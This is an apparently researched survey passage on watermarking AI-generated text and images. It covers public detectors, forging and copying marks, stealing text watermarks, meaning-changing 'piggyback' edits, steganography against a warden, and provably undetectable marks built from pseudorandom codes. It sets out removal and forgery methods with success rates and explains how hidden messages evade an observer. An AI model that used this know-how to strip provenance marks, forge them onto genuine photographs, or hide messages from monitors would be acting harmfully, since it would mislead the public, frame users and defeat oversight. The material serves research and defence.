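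Such monitoring requires the provider to keep some record of what people submit. Rijo reports that Google deletes files after returning a result but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours. If that signature can match slightly altered copies, it could reveal a quick attack, but not one spread over several weeks. Some users would rather the provider neither saw nor kept their submissions. *VOW* (2026) describes a way to test text without showing it to the detection service, but acknowledges that the service then can't spot related queries.

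*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) instead makes the detector's answers uninformative. The detector rejects a picture if it fails either of two tests, only one of which depends on the long-term secret. The designers set the thresholds so that a picture changed enough to fail the secret-dependent test almost certainly fails the other one too. An attacker could therefore predict the answers without the secret, and so learns nothing about it from them. The proof covers attackers who submit queries in batches, and it assumes that the detector gives the same answer for all hidden codewords close to a valid one.

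All these defences require the provider to run the detector on its own server, so the public has to trust the provider. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues give two examples of how this trust might fail in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023). A patient may not want to send a medical summary to an AI company to find out whether AI wrote it. A court should not rely on a company accused of producing a harmful text to say whether the text carries its mark.

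### Marks that anyone can check but only one party can make

Fairoze and colleagues' solution is a watermark based on digital signatures. A digital signature uses two keys. The owner signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, which is of no use for signing. Their method hides a signature in a model's text as follows:

1. The model writes a short opening block, for example 16 characters, in the usual way.
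2. A program computes a hash of the block, a string of bits that changes unpredictably if anyone alters a character, and signs it with the secret key.
3. The model writes another block. The program hashes this too, and keeps it only if the result matches the next two bits of the signature. Otherwise the model tries again, and needs four attempts on average.
4. The model and the program continue in this way until the text contains the whole signature, which takes 328 bits.

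A reader's software hashes the blocks again, reassembles the signature and checks it against the opening block. When the model has too little choice to find a matching block, the program can accept a few wrong bits and use an error-correcting code to repair them. In a test on 250 prompts, an AI judge's scores showed no clear difference in quality between marked and unmarked text.

The detector contains no secret, so queries can't reveal one. To forge the mark on new text, an attacker would have to forge the digital signature, which cryptographers consider infeasible. Attackers can still copy a complete signed passage.

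Anyone free to edit the text can remove the mark very easily, as its designers acknowledge. Changing one character in the opening block breaks the signature that follows, and an attacker can do this to every signed passage. The designers guarantee detection only if an unbroken stretch about twice as long as a signed passage survives. Even in the most compact version, a signed passage is about 1,000 tokens long, so the mark is no use for emails or short answers.

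Signing a picture directly has the same weakness. A program can sign everything except the lowest bit of each colour value and hide the signature in those bits. The change is invisible, but saving the picture as a JPEG destroys the signature. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, propose signing an embedding instead, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to summarise the picture. These numbers should stay nearly the same when somebody crops or compresses the picture. An ordinary robust watermark carries the embedding and its signature. Anyone can read the two out, verify the signature, and compare the signed embedding with one newly computed from the picture.

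The paper proves that this would be robust and unforgeable if its components were good enough, but they are not yet. A compact signature takes 384 bits, but TrustMark can carry only about 200. The mark could instead carry a reference to a database, but then nobody could check a picture while the database was offline.

The embedding is a more serious problem because an attacker can manipulate it. The best version of SSCD, an embedding model, placed an edited copy of a picture closer to the original than an unrelated picture in 98.6 per cent of comparisons. That figure fell to 5.7 per cent after an attack that changed no colour value by more than 4 levels out of 255. A forger could use such changes to make an unrelated picture match an embedding the provider had signed.

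Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues designed this scheme to survive accidental damage, not deliberate removal. They suggest that removal would also become harder as the components improve, since with perfect ones an attacker could erase the mark only by visibly changing the picture. Cryptography can also hide the key of an ordinary watermark, by letting a provider prove that a result is correct without revealing how it was computed. But *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* points out that an attacker can still learn from the yes or no result whether the last edit worked. The public needs some access to a detector to check a mark, and that access helps people who want to remove it.

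### How much a public text detector helps

The size of that help depends on what the detector reveals and on how easily people can remove the mark without it. Researchers at Meta measured both for text. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, used 1,000 questions and answers. They tried to remove marks from AI answers averaging 360 tokens and to forge marks on human ones. The detector's false alarm rate was one in a thousand. This table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Aaronson's rule with one key:

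| Attack | No detector | Yes or no | Scores for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rewording the text | 70.4 | 81.4 | 99.9 |
| Removal by replacing 10% of words | 1.5 | 1.6 | 72.2 |
| Forgery by rewording the text | 0.0 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Forgery by replacing 10% of words | 0.2 | 0.3 | 56.3 |

Publishing a score for every token would be reckless. A yes-or-no detector did much less harm. The attackers used it mainly to know when to stop. They could try mild rewordings first and keep the first one that passed, which removed more marks and changed the texts less.

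The yes-or-no figures may understate the danger, because Milis and colleagues didn't use the detector's answers to map the watermark, which a sensitivity attack would do. Mapping is harder in text than in a picture with a fixed pattern, since the favoured words change with the preceding tokens. But an attacker with a text at the detection threshold can still swap one word and see whether the answer changes.

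Milis and colleagues also propose a compromise, in which the provider marks text with two keys and publishes a detector for only one of them. The model uses each key for about half the tokens. An attacker who works against the public detector changes the public half of the signal more than the private half, and the provider can test for this imbalance.

Milis and colleagues then tested attackers who knew about the second test and stopped before the imbalance became obvious, using a public detector that showed a score for every token. Rewording with this help got past both of the provider's tests 98.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for blind rewording, and changed the text only slightly more. Forgery by replacing words succeeded in up to 44.7 per cent of cases. They call the risk to the provider "real but bounded", which is fair for removal, since blind rewording already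 works so well. The public is less well protected against forgery. The public detector alone accepted 99.9 per cent of those word-replacement forgeries, so a newspaper using it would still have to ask the provider for the private result.

### Who can use which detector

Google opened its SynthID Detector site to everyone in October 2026, after testing it with selected users for more than a year. As of December 2026, the site does not check text. Simons reports that OpenAI also lets people check media for SynthID marks on its own website.

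Anthropic offers its text detector only as a private preview. Organisations that can apply include regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU. Some businesses that have to check the marks on their own Claude output can use it too. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. It already runs a free public checker for the signed metadata in files, which carries less risk because checking a signature doesn't require a secret.

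Meta has published the code for VideoSeal and for a text watermark called TextSeal. Anyone can use the TextSeal code to mark text with their own key and test for that mark, but testing for someone else's mark also requires that person's key. Milis and colleagues observe that most providers of text models still keep their detectors private.

Google has published error rates for the version of SynthID that it supplies to partners. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, reports that this version detected 99.72 per cent of marked images at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, after 30 kinds of alteration such as cropping, compression and added noise. The next best method detected 83.37 per cent. When the testers combined alterations at full strength, the figures were 98.06 and 55.96 per cent. These results do not cover the public website, and the alterations did not include attacks guided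 by the detector's answers. Anthropic's guide to its marks gives no error rates.

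## Can a mark be forged or moved onto genuine content?

A mark can be forged, and it can be moved onto genuine content. By 2000 researchers had shown how to claim other people's marked pictures as their own and how to copy a mark from one picture to another without the key. Others have since forged marks in AI text and images. Tying a mark to the content that carries it makes forgery harder, but edits to that content then break the mark more easily.

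### The counterfeit original

Photographers and studios hoped that watermarks would prove who owned a picture. Craver, Memon and colleagues (1998), in *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques*, showed that without agreed rules for marking, anyone could claim any marked picture. The false claimant doesn't have to remove or even read the owner's mark. With the earlier example of 10,000 values and a pattern of +1s and −1s, the attack works like this:

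1. A photographer adds a secret pattern, A, to an original picture and publishes the result.
2. A rival downloads the published picture, makes up a random pattern, B, and subtracts it. The rival calls the result the true original.
3. The rival claims to have made the published picture by adding B to that original. The sum is correct.

*Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure Against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks* (Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith, 2003) describes how a judge might try to settle this. An "original" that someone derived from the published picture should still contain the true owner's mark, so the judge tests each side's original for the other side's pattern. Subtracting the photographer's original from the rival's leaves A − B, where A is the photographer's pattern and B is the rival's, and the score for A is about 1. Subtracting the rival's original from the photographer's leaves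 B − A, and the score for B is also about 1, so each original seems to come from the other. A dated deposit of the photographer's original would settle the matter, but the proof of ownership would then come from the deposit rather than the watermark.

Craver and colleagues proposed that the owner generate the pattern from a one-way hash of the original. The rival then faces a circular problem, because computing the fake original requires a pattern that must itself be computed from that fake.

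Adelsbach and colleagues note that the rival can get around this circularity by guessing. A program generates fake originals, computes the pattern for each, and stops when the detector happens to find one of those patterns in the published picture. This takes about a thousand tries if the detector's false alarm rate is one in a thousand, and about a million if the rate is one in a million, which is still little work for a computer. Other researchers broke the hash-based designs with even fewer tries.

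Adelsbach and colleagues' remedy is to accept only marks that contain a trusted party's digital signature, which a rival can't compute. Their proof holds as long as the attacker cannot ask the trusted party to sign anything. The mark must also be able to hold a lot of data, since they expected secure signatures to be several thousand bits long.

Li and Chang (2004), in *On the Possibility of Non-invertible Watermarking Schemes*, found that the problem can be solved without a trusted party if false alarms are rare enough. The owner picks a short random key, and a generator expands it into a long pattern. A judge accepts only patterns that come from such a key. These are a tiny fraction of all possible patterns, so hardly any picture contains one by accident.

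The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a rival had a program that could find valid patterns in marked pictures. Anyone could then hide a sequence of +1s and −1s in a picture and run the program on it. If the program succeeded, the sequence probably came from the generator, and if it failed, the sequence was probably random. But cryptographers believe that no efficient program can tell this generator's output from a random sequence, so the rival's program should not exist.

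The guarantee holds only if the work is large or the mark is strong. In Li and Chang's illustration, the mark is a hundredth as strong as the content, and accidental matches become rare only in works of more than about three billion values, a thousand times as many as in a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel colour picture. If the mark is a tenth as strong as the content, as in the running example, the threshold falls to about 300,000 values.

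Public detectors for AI marks mostly avoid this attack, because it depends on the claimant choosing a pattern after seeing the picture. Google tests files with its own detector, and an outsider cannot add a key to it. The attack can work again when claimants supply their own keys. At a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, someone who tries a thousand keys on a human-written essay will on average find one that makes the essay test as marked. A court should therefore ask for proof that the claimant chose the key before the essay appeared.

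### Copying a mark between pictures

In the copy attack, the forger moves a real mark to a picture that never had one. Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel (2000), in *Watermark copy attack*, did this without knowing the key or the marking method:

1. They filtered a marked picture to estimate the mark hidden in it.
2. They adapted the estimate to a different picture.
3. They added it to that picture.

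Filtering works because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, while a mark often varies from pixel to pixel. Suppose four pixels of clear sky all have value 150, and the embedder changes them to 151, 149, 151 and 151. A filter that replaces each pixel with the average of the four gives 150.5. Subtracting that from the marked values leaves +0.5, −1.5, +0.5 and +0.5, which have the same signs as the embedder's changes.

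The filter makes more mistakes in textured areas, but as with removal, getting 70 per cent of the signs right is enough. If the forger adds such an estimate to a genuine picture at two and a half times the usual strength, the picture scores about 1, the same as a properly marked one. The change is about 40 decibels, which is still hard to see.

Kutter and colleagues found the attack very effective on both commercial and non-commercial schemes. *Attack modelling* (Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and colleagues, 2001) included it in a benchmark of six kinds of test, and almost all the marking methods did poorly overall.

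The natural defence is to make the pattern depend on the picture, as SynthID's designers do. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, tested this defence in three neural schemes. They took the exact difference between each marked picture and its unmarked original, added it to an unrelated picture, and calculated how many message bits a decoder could recover. For Meta's PixelSeal and VideoSeal, the number fell from more than 200 bits to less than one. For Adobe's TrustMark, it fell from 51 to 6, so a small part of the mark did transfer.

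A content-dependent mark has to rely on features of the picture that survive compression and cropping, or ordinary handling would break it. Relying on those features can let a forger invisibly change an unrelated picture so that it matches the summary of a signed one, as the work on public detectors showed. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that only signed metadata currently prevents forgery, though it lacks the robustness of watermarks.

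### Neural marks without a key

A forger who can run the program that embeds a mark can use it to forge the mark instead of copying one from a marked picture. In a classical scheme, the forger also needs the key. PixelSeal, VideoSeal and TrustMark have no key, so everyone who runs the same encoder and decoder writes and reads the same marks.

Gesny and Giboulot imagine a service that hides each customer's identity in the pictures it generates, and a forger who wants to frame a customer called Camille. The forger has one of Camille's pictures and knows the whole system except for any secret key. If the system has no key, the forger can use the decoder to read the bits that identify Camille and the encoder to write them into any other picture.

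Keeping part of the decoder secret helps very little. In PixelSeal, a neural network turns the picture into 768 numbers, and a final step computes each bit from a weighted sum of them plus a constant. If the provider hides only the weights and constants, a forger can mark pictures with known messages, run the network on them, and solve for the hidden values. Each bit has 769 unknowns, and each picture gives one equation per bit, so 769 pictures are enough.

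These attacks require a copy of the networks, which outsiders can get for VideoSeal but not for SynthID. Keeping the networks secret is fragile protection, because a provider whose networks leak would have to train new ones, while the owner of a keyed scheme could switch keys the same day.

Gesny and Giboulot's alternative, Secure Neural Watermarking, adds a key to a network of PixelSeal's design. The message becomes a 768-dimensional vector, and the key is a secret rotation applied to it. The encoder hides the rotated vector in the picture. The decoder recovers it, but only someone with the key can undo the rotation and read the message.

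A two-bit version is simple enough to draw on paper. Its four messages are arrows pointing to the corners of a square, and the key turns the square by, say, 20 degrees. A forger without the key doesn't know where to point the arrow to write a particular message.

Gesny and Giboulot call a scheme secure for a given number of marked pictures if a forger who studies that many does no better than chance on average. Keyless schemes stop being secure once the forger has about as many pictures as there are numbers in the network's output. The keyed scheme is secure for any number of pictures, but only against a forger who uses principal component analysis, a method that looks for the directions in which the arrows vary most. The corners of a square spread equally in every direction, so the method finds no direction that stands out.

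This guarantee is narrower than it may sound. Anyone who plotted the four arrows would see a square and could measure its rotation. Finding the corresponding shape among noisy arrows in 768 dimensions would be much harder, but Gesny and Giboulot do not test methods that look for it. Their design can also use messages whose arrows have no such corners, although their experiments did not use any.

The key doesn't stop a forger from copying Camille's whole arrow without understanding it. Gesny and Giboulot treat this as a separate problem that depends on how sensitive the decoder is to small changes. They estimate that a tiny change to a picture can move PixelSeal's output by up to 1,079 times the size of the change. The figure is 595 for VideoSeal, 120 for TrustMark, and 1 for the hand-built Broken Arrows. If the decoder is highly sensitive, a forger may be able to alter a genuine photograph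 invisibly until the decoder outputs Camille's arrow.

The first version of the keyed scheme was also worse than its rivals at preventing a mark from being copied between pictures. Despite the key, 87 of 678 bits moved to the new picture. Gesny and Giboulot then trained the network further, penalising it whenever it detected one picture's mark in another, which reduced the number to 0.2.

The new scheme can also carry a longer message. Gesny and Giboulot give its maximum capacity as 656 bits, compared with 256 for PixelSeal and VideoSeal. The older schemes confine the message to 256 dimensions, while the new one uses all 768. The 256-bit figure is the length of the older schemes' codewords, and a decoder could reliably recover somewhat less, about 240 bits for PixelSeal. On the same measure, the new scheme reached 678 to 686 bits, slightly above its stated maximum.

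That is enough for a 384-bit digital signature, which TrustMark is too small to hold. Heavy editing still reduces the capacity. After the picture was cropped to half its size, the new scheme could carry only 102 bits and PixelSeal 144.

### Stealing the mark in text

Every answer marked with a text watermark reveals a little about which words its key makes more likely. In the earlier example, the green list contains "overcast" and "cloudy". If a model continues "The weather today is cold and" 100 times, "overcast" should appear about 69 times with the watermark instead of 30 without it, and "grey" about 15 times instead of 50. Anyone who compares the marked and unmarked counts can guess which word is green.

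Jovanović, Staab and Vechev automated the forging of text watermarks in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024). Their program sent many prompts to a marked model, compared its word choices with those in ordinary text, and built an approximate list of the words the mark made more likely after each context. A forger can make another model prefer those words, and someone who wants to remove the mark can make that model avoid them. The attack cost less than $50 and succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on average, both at forging and at removing marks that researchers had considered safe.

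Schemes that leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average are also vulnerable to this in principle. SynthID-Text, for example, still favors the same tokens each time a given four-token sequence comes before them. However, most four-token sequences are rare, so an attacker needs a lot of marked text to learn many of these preferences.

Forgeries made this way may also leave traces. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues found in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2025) that a forger's program marks text better in contexts it has seen before, while a genuine embedder, which has the key, does not. A provider can test for this difference, but someone who sees only a yes or no from a public detector cannot.

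### Keeping the mark and changing the meaning

A forger can avoid this work by starting with text that already carries the mark and editing it. Pang, Hu and colleagues call this piggyback spoofing in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024). A robust mark survives small edits, including those that reverse the text's meaning.

Suppose a model's 200-token answer about a medicine includes the sentence "It is not safe to take this medicine with alcohol." Someone deletes "not" and posts the answer as the model's advice.

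With SynthID-Text, the deletion removes one token and changes the random bits of the next four, leaving the other 195 tokens' bits unchanged. If the answer scored 0.53 before the edit, which is 4.6 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, it would score about 4.5 standard deviations above that average afterward. The detector would report the mark almost as confidently as before, although the edited answer now gives the opposite of the model's advice.

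Raising the threshold would not help, because correcting a spelling mistake disturbs the mark as much as the deletion does. With the text mark based on digital signatures, the altered sentence fails verification if the signature covers it, but this sensitivity to small edits also makes the mark very easy to remove. A mark tied to the meaning of sentences, such as SAMark, would catch the deletion only if its measure of meaning placed the two versions far apart, which it may not do because they share nearly all their words.

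*SEAL* (Arabi, Witter and colleagues, 2025) describes the same conflict in images made by diffusion models, where a mark that is harder to remove is also easier to attach to unrelated pictures. These models gradually turn random noise into a picture, and several schemes hide a mark in the starting noise. An attacker who can reverse the process recovers the noise from a marked picture and uses it to generate a different one, which also carries the mark.

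SEAL makes the noise depend on what the picture shows:

1. The model generates a draft picture, and a second program writes a caption for it.
2. A third program converts the caption into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The embedder combines those numbers with a secret value to choose the noise for each of 1,024 patches.
4. The model generates the final picture from that noise.

To test a picture, the detector captions it, calculates from the caption what the noise should have been, and compares this with the noise it recovers by reversing the generation. If too few patches match, it reports no mark. If someone forges the mark onto a picture of something else, the caption should differ and the picture should fail the test.

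Arabi and colleagues also tried an image version of the piggyback edit, pasting an object, such as a cat, onto marked pictures at 30 to 60 per cent of the picture's size. They measured detection on a scale where 1 means the detector always ranks an edited picture as more suspicious than an untouched one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. SEAL's basic test scored only 0.551, because adding a cat may barely change the picture's caption. A second test, which looks for clusters of mismatched patches, raised the score to 0.982. Three earlier noise-based schemes, which do not check whether the mark fits the content, scored 0.

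SEAL's protection is weaker against an attacker who has the model. When attackers reused the recovered noise for a new picture, SEAL scored 0.708. Its designers admit that some existing marks are harder to remove than SEAL's. They accept this because they expect a persistent attacker to remove most marks anyway, and they consider resistance to forgery more important for protecting a provider's reputation.

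### Who a forged mark harms

A photographer could lose credibility if someone added an AI mark to a genuine picture of a crime or a protest, because a public detector would then support the claim that the picture was fake. Kherraz thinks such forgeries would completely erode public trust in watermarks, even if the detectors worked well otherwise. A low false alarm rate does not protect against forgery, because it measures only how often a detector flags unmarked content by accident.

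When a mark identifies a user, a forgery may leave someone like Camille having to explain a picture she never made. Reading errors could do similar damage if a service trusted the decoded message without checking it. Gesny and Giboulot calculate that a decoder that reads 99.7 per cent of bits correctly still gets at least one bit of a 256-bit codeword wrong in more than half of all pictures. A service that names users therefore needs error correction, and should return no name when the reading is doubtful.

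Zhao and colleagues write that watermarks can help prove whether a model produced harmful content attributed to it. A forged or piggybacked mark can therefore also harm the provider, because it is misleading evidence that the provider's model produced the content. The provider could defend itself by comparing the disputed item with stored copies of everything its model has produced, but that archive would be costly and would expose private conversations. Arabi and colleagues add that searching the archive gets harder as it grows.

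As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone forging an AI watermark to discredit a genuine photograph or frame a user. The successful forgeries described here all come from research. Public detectors are new, so until recently few people could check for a watermark and be misled by a forged one.

There may also be an easier way to make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. If an AI service edits uploaded photographs and marks the results, anyone can upload a genuine one and ask for a trivial change. The service returns it with a real mark, so neither a secret key nor a better test for forgeries would reveal the deception.

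## What does it take for a mark to be undetectable without the key?

A mark can be undetectable without the key if the embedder can sample from exactly the distribution it has to imitate and the content contains enough randomness. A generative model can meet the first condition because its marked output only has to match what the same model would have produced without the mark. Altering finished photographs can't meet it, because nobody knows their exact distribution. An undetectable mark doesn't reduce quality in any way that a feasible test could measure, but people may still be able to remove or copy it.

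### The prisoners' problem

The theory comes from steganography. In *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984), Gustavus Simmons imagined two prisoners planning an escape by letter. A warden reads everything they write and will punish them if he sees anything in code. Encrypted letters would give them away, so they need letters that the warden can't distinguish from innocent ones.

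*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* summarises Simmons's solution, in which the prisoners attach a code to each readable letter to prove who wrote it and use some of the code's bits for secret messages. If they use 5 of 20 bits this way, a forger's chance of guessing a valid code rises from about one in a million to one in 33,000. Simmons showed that finding the hidden bits could be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

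With a watermark, the embedder and detector correspond to the prisoners, and the user corresponds to the warden. A user who only looks for the mark is like a warden who only reads the messages. A user who tries to remove it is more like the wartime postal censors who reworded telegrams in case they held hidden messages. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wrote back to ask whether father was dead or deceased.

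### How much a mark gives away

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring the security of a hidden message by relative entropy. If P(x) is the probability of an item x in innocent content, and Q(x) is its probability in marked content, then

D = sum of P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x)) over all possible items

D is zero when the two distributions are identical, and then no observer can do better than guess, even with unlimited computing power. Otherwise, D limits how well any observer can do. For an observer who never raises a false alarm,

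miss rate ≥ 2^(−D)

Suppose a text watermark adds 0.01 bits of relative entropy per token and the tokens are independent, so the amounts add up. A text of 100 tokens then gives 1 bit, and an observer who never raises a false alarm must miss at least half of all marked texts. At 1,000 tokens the total is 10 bits, and the minimum miss rate drops to 1 in 1,024. These minimums apply even to the best possible observer, and the real miss rate may be much higher. An observer who tolerates some false alarms may miss fewer marked texts.

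The earlier example added a pattern of ±1 to 10,000 values with a standard deviation of 10. If the values follow a bell curve and each file has a new pattern, D is about 0.36 bits per file, so an observer who sees a single marked file must miss the mark at least 78 per cent of the time. Over 100 files, D reaches 36 bits and the lower bound on the miss rate falls below one in ten billion. The bound then offers almost no protection, which agrees with the earlier test based on variance.

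### The square-root law

An embedder with an exact model of its content's distribution could compensate for its changes and keep D at zero. For photographs and recordings, only imperfect models are available, so every change disturbs the distribution a little. Andrew Ker, Tomáš Filler and colleagues worked out the consequences in papers from 2007 onwards.

Relative entropy grows with the square of a small disturbance. If an embedder alters a fraction f of n values, then roughly

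D = constant × n × f²

To keep D fixed as n grows, the embedder has to reduce f in proportion to 1/√n. The number of altered values, n × f, therefore grows only in proportion to √n. If 100 changes are safe among 10,000 values, only 1,000 are safe among a million. Ker and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with photographs of different sizes.

The law applies to collections as well as to single files. If a provider adds a post-hoc mark of the same strength to every picture, each picture adds roughly the same amount to D. An observer who knows the distribution of unmarked pictures well enough will eventually collect enough marked ones to notice the mark. The provider could delay this by weakening the mark as it releases more pictures, but its own detector would then find the mark less reliably.

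### Choosing content instead of altering it

The square-root law doesn't apply if the sender can obtain fresh samples of innocent content and choose among them. In 2002 Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, proved that a simple method of choosing is secure:

1. The sender draws a sample of what an innocent person might write next, such as the next email.
2. A function with a secret key turns the sample and a running counter into a 0 or a 1.
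3. If that is the bit the sender wants to convey, she sends the sample. Otherwise she draws another, and usually needs about two attempts.
4. She raises the counter by one and moves on to the next bit.

The receiver has the same key and counter, so he can compute the bits from the emails. The function's results look like coin tosses to anyone without the key, so choosing emails by them favours no kind of email over another. Hopper and colleagues prove that a warden who could recognise the chosen emails could also distinguish the keyed function from a truly random one, which cryptographers consider infeasible. The hidden message can grow in proportion to the number of emails. The public text mark based on digital signatures uses the same kind of trial and error.

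The first of the proof's two conditions is that every possible sample must have a probability below one half, because the sender needs alternatives to choose from. When the samples only just meet this condition, about a quarter of the bits come out wrong, and the sender needs an error-correcting code that roughly doubles the length of the message.

The second condition is a perfect sampler, which Hopper and colleagues call the weakest point of their method. A person asked to write another email as if the first had never existed will probably still be influenced by the first, and a real warden could exploit that. This was close to a fatal objection to the prisoners using the method, because in 2002 no machine could write their letters for them.

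### An undetectable mark in text

A language model provides the sampler that Hopper and colleagues lacked. It can draw any number of continuations, and it also gives the exact probability of every possible next token. The marked text only has to pass for the model's own unmarked writing, not for human writing.

In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) used this to build the first text mark that meets the strict definition of undetectability. Under that definition, an observer can ask any questions of the original model and of a second model that may be marked, choosing each question in light of earlier answers. The observer then guesses whether the second model is marked. The mark is undetectable if no efficient program can guess more than negligibly better than chance. "Negligibly" means that the advantage shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ,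 where λ is a security setting that also determines the length of the key.

SynthID-Text guarantees less, because its fixed key can bias different answers in the same way. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary watermark that makes a model produce only excellent pictures of dogs. No single picture would look wrong, but anyone who requested ten would notice that they all showed dogs.

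Christ and colleagues avoid such patterns by using a new sequence of secret numbers for every answer, without having to store the sequence or send it to the detector. They treat text as a string of bits and mark it as follows:

1. The model starts its answer in the ordinary way, with true randomness. For each bit, a program records −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the bit it wrote. A toss-up adds 1 to the total and a certainty adds 0. This total is the text's empirical entropy.
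2. When the total reaches λ, the program uses everything written so far as a serial number. At λ = 128, two answers will practically never share one by chance.
3. For each later bit, the key, the serial number and the position produce a number u between 0 and 1. The model writes a 1 if u is no larger than the probability of a 1, and a 0 otherwise.

To an observer without the key, u looks random, so each bit still has the probability the model gave it. The detector has no record of where the opening ended, so it tries every possible opening as the serial number. It then scores each later bit as ln(1/u) for a 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) for a 0. Unmarked bits score 1 on average. Marked bits average 1.69 if the model gave 0 and 1 equal probability, and 1.33 if it gave one of them a probability of 90 per cent.

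The audit of Claude that looked for a fixed preference among four fruits would not detect this mark. If the model chose the 40-digit number first, those digits would supply a new serial number each time. If the auditor dictated the digits, there would not be enough entropy for marking to begin.

The proof requires entropy on the order of λ√L for a text of L bits, so a text four times as long needs twice as much entropy in total, or half as much per bit. The √L comes from chance variation in the score. At 17 bits per token, a 1,000-token answer is about 17,000 bits long, and its score without a watermark has a standard deviation of about 130. The proof sets the threshold λ standard deviations above the average score for unmarked text. At λ = 128, a marked answer would have to score 16,700 above that average, but even an answer in which every bit was a fair coin toss would typically score only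 11,800 above it. A lower threshold would be more practical. At six standard deviations, about 1,100 bits of entropy would be enough, or slightly more than one per token.

No design can keep a mark undetectable in answers with very little entropy. If a prompt has only about a thousand likely answers, an observer can submit it many thousands of times, count how often each answer appears, and compare the counts with those of the original model. Christ and colleagues prove that an observer can detect a mark in answers with t bits of entropy by making roughly 2^t queries. That is about a thousand queries at 10 bits, which is easy, but about 10^30 at 100 bits, which is infeasible.

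They also prove that a useful mark cannot remain hidden from an observer with unlimited computing power, who could collect a modest number of answers and test every possible key on them. Cachin's D may therefore be large over many answers. The mark is protected by the amount of computation needed to exploit that difference, since a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

### Codes that look random

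This first scheme is fragile because the detector needs the serial number intact. Changing one word of the opening makes the watermark in the rest of the text undetectable. A second version starts a new serial number whenever the text has supplied enough fresh entropy, but its detector still needs an unbroken stretch of text to survive.

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) replaces the serial number with a code that tolerates scattered changes. Error-correcting codes work by adding structure, such as repetition, but an undetectable mark must have no structure that an outsider can find. A pseudorandom code meets both requirements with secret parity checks. The key specifies many small groups of positions in a string of bits. The encoder produces a string in which every group contains an even number of 1s, then flips some bits at random to disguise the pattern. The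 model uses the result in place of its ordinary random numbers, with a new string for each answer.

In an unrelated string, about half of the groups contain an even number of 1s. In a marked string, the share is

share = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)^t / 2

where t is the number of positions in each group and e is the fraction of bits that the encoder or a later editor has flipped. This table gives the percentage of groups that still pass:

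| Bits flipped | 3 positions per group | 7 positions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| 20% | 60.8 | 51.4 |
| 30% | 53.2 | 50.1 |

With 10,000 groups, chance moves the percentage for unmarked content by about half a point. At 30 per cent flipped, the detector can therefore recognise the mark easily with groups of three but not at all with groups of seven. Larger groups are harder for an outsider to discover because there are far more of them to try, so the designer has to trade robustness for secrecy.

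Predictable text introduces errors into the mark before anyone edits it. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal chances, it can copy the code's bit. If it gives 1 a 90 per cent chance, it has to write 1 most of the time even when the code contains a 0, so it can match the code in at most 60 per cent of cases. At that 40 per cent error rate, only 50.4 per cent of groups of three would pass. These codes therefore need entropy throughout the text. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) takes up this limitation and defines the codes over a vocabulary of symbols as well as over bits.

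Christ and Gunn prove that, given enough entropy, the mark can survive random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half. If the text is also varied enough, the mark can survive random deletions. The proof assumes that these edits don't depend on the key, and it doesn't cover a paraphraser, which reorders and replaces whole phrases.

The secrecy depends on the difficulty of learning parity with noise, the problem of finding hidden parity rules in data with random errors. Cryptographers have studied this problem for decades and think it is hard. The proof needs either a strong version of the assumption that it is hard, or the ordinary version plus a second assumption. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that the second assumption was false at the settings Christ and Gunn first used, and they changed the settings without losing any results. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative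 AI Models* (2026) still cites the strong version as the basis for these codes.

The same codes help the prisoners. Hopper and colleagues' first method needs a shared counter, so it fails if a letter goes missing. Christ and Gunn's version, which uses these codes, needs no shared record of what the prisoners have sent, and the message survives even if a warden changes some symbols at random.

*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that any robust, undetectable watermark must contain a pseudorandom code in some form. If attackers can query a detector, the code must also withstand queries to its decoder, which is more than Christ and Gunn's original definition requires.

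### The same codes in pictures

Pictures provide more entropy than text. In the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 2.1, the starting noise consists of 16,384 numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) set the signs of those numbers with a pseudorandom code and left their sizes random. To test a picture, the detector estimates the starting noise, as SEAL's detector does, and checks whether its signs fit the code. A mark added to a finished picture couldn't have the same guarantee of undetectability without further assumptions, because anyone who had the original could see that it had changed.

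Gunn and colleagues compared their mark with eight others, and only theirs preserved quality on all three of the standard measures they used, with both collections of prompts. Another mark, Gaussian Shading, also leaves a single picture's distribution unchanged, but it reuses the same signs every time. When they repeatedly requested pictures of a rose breaking through ice with this mark, the flower was always in the same place.

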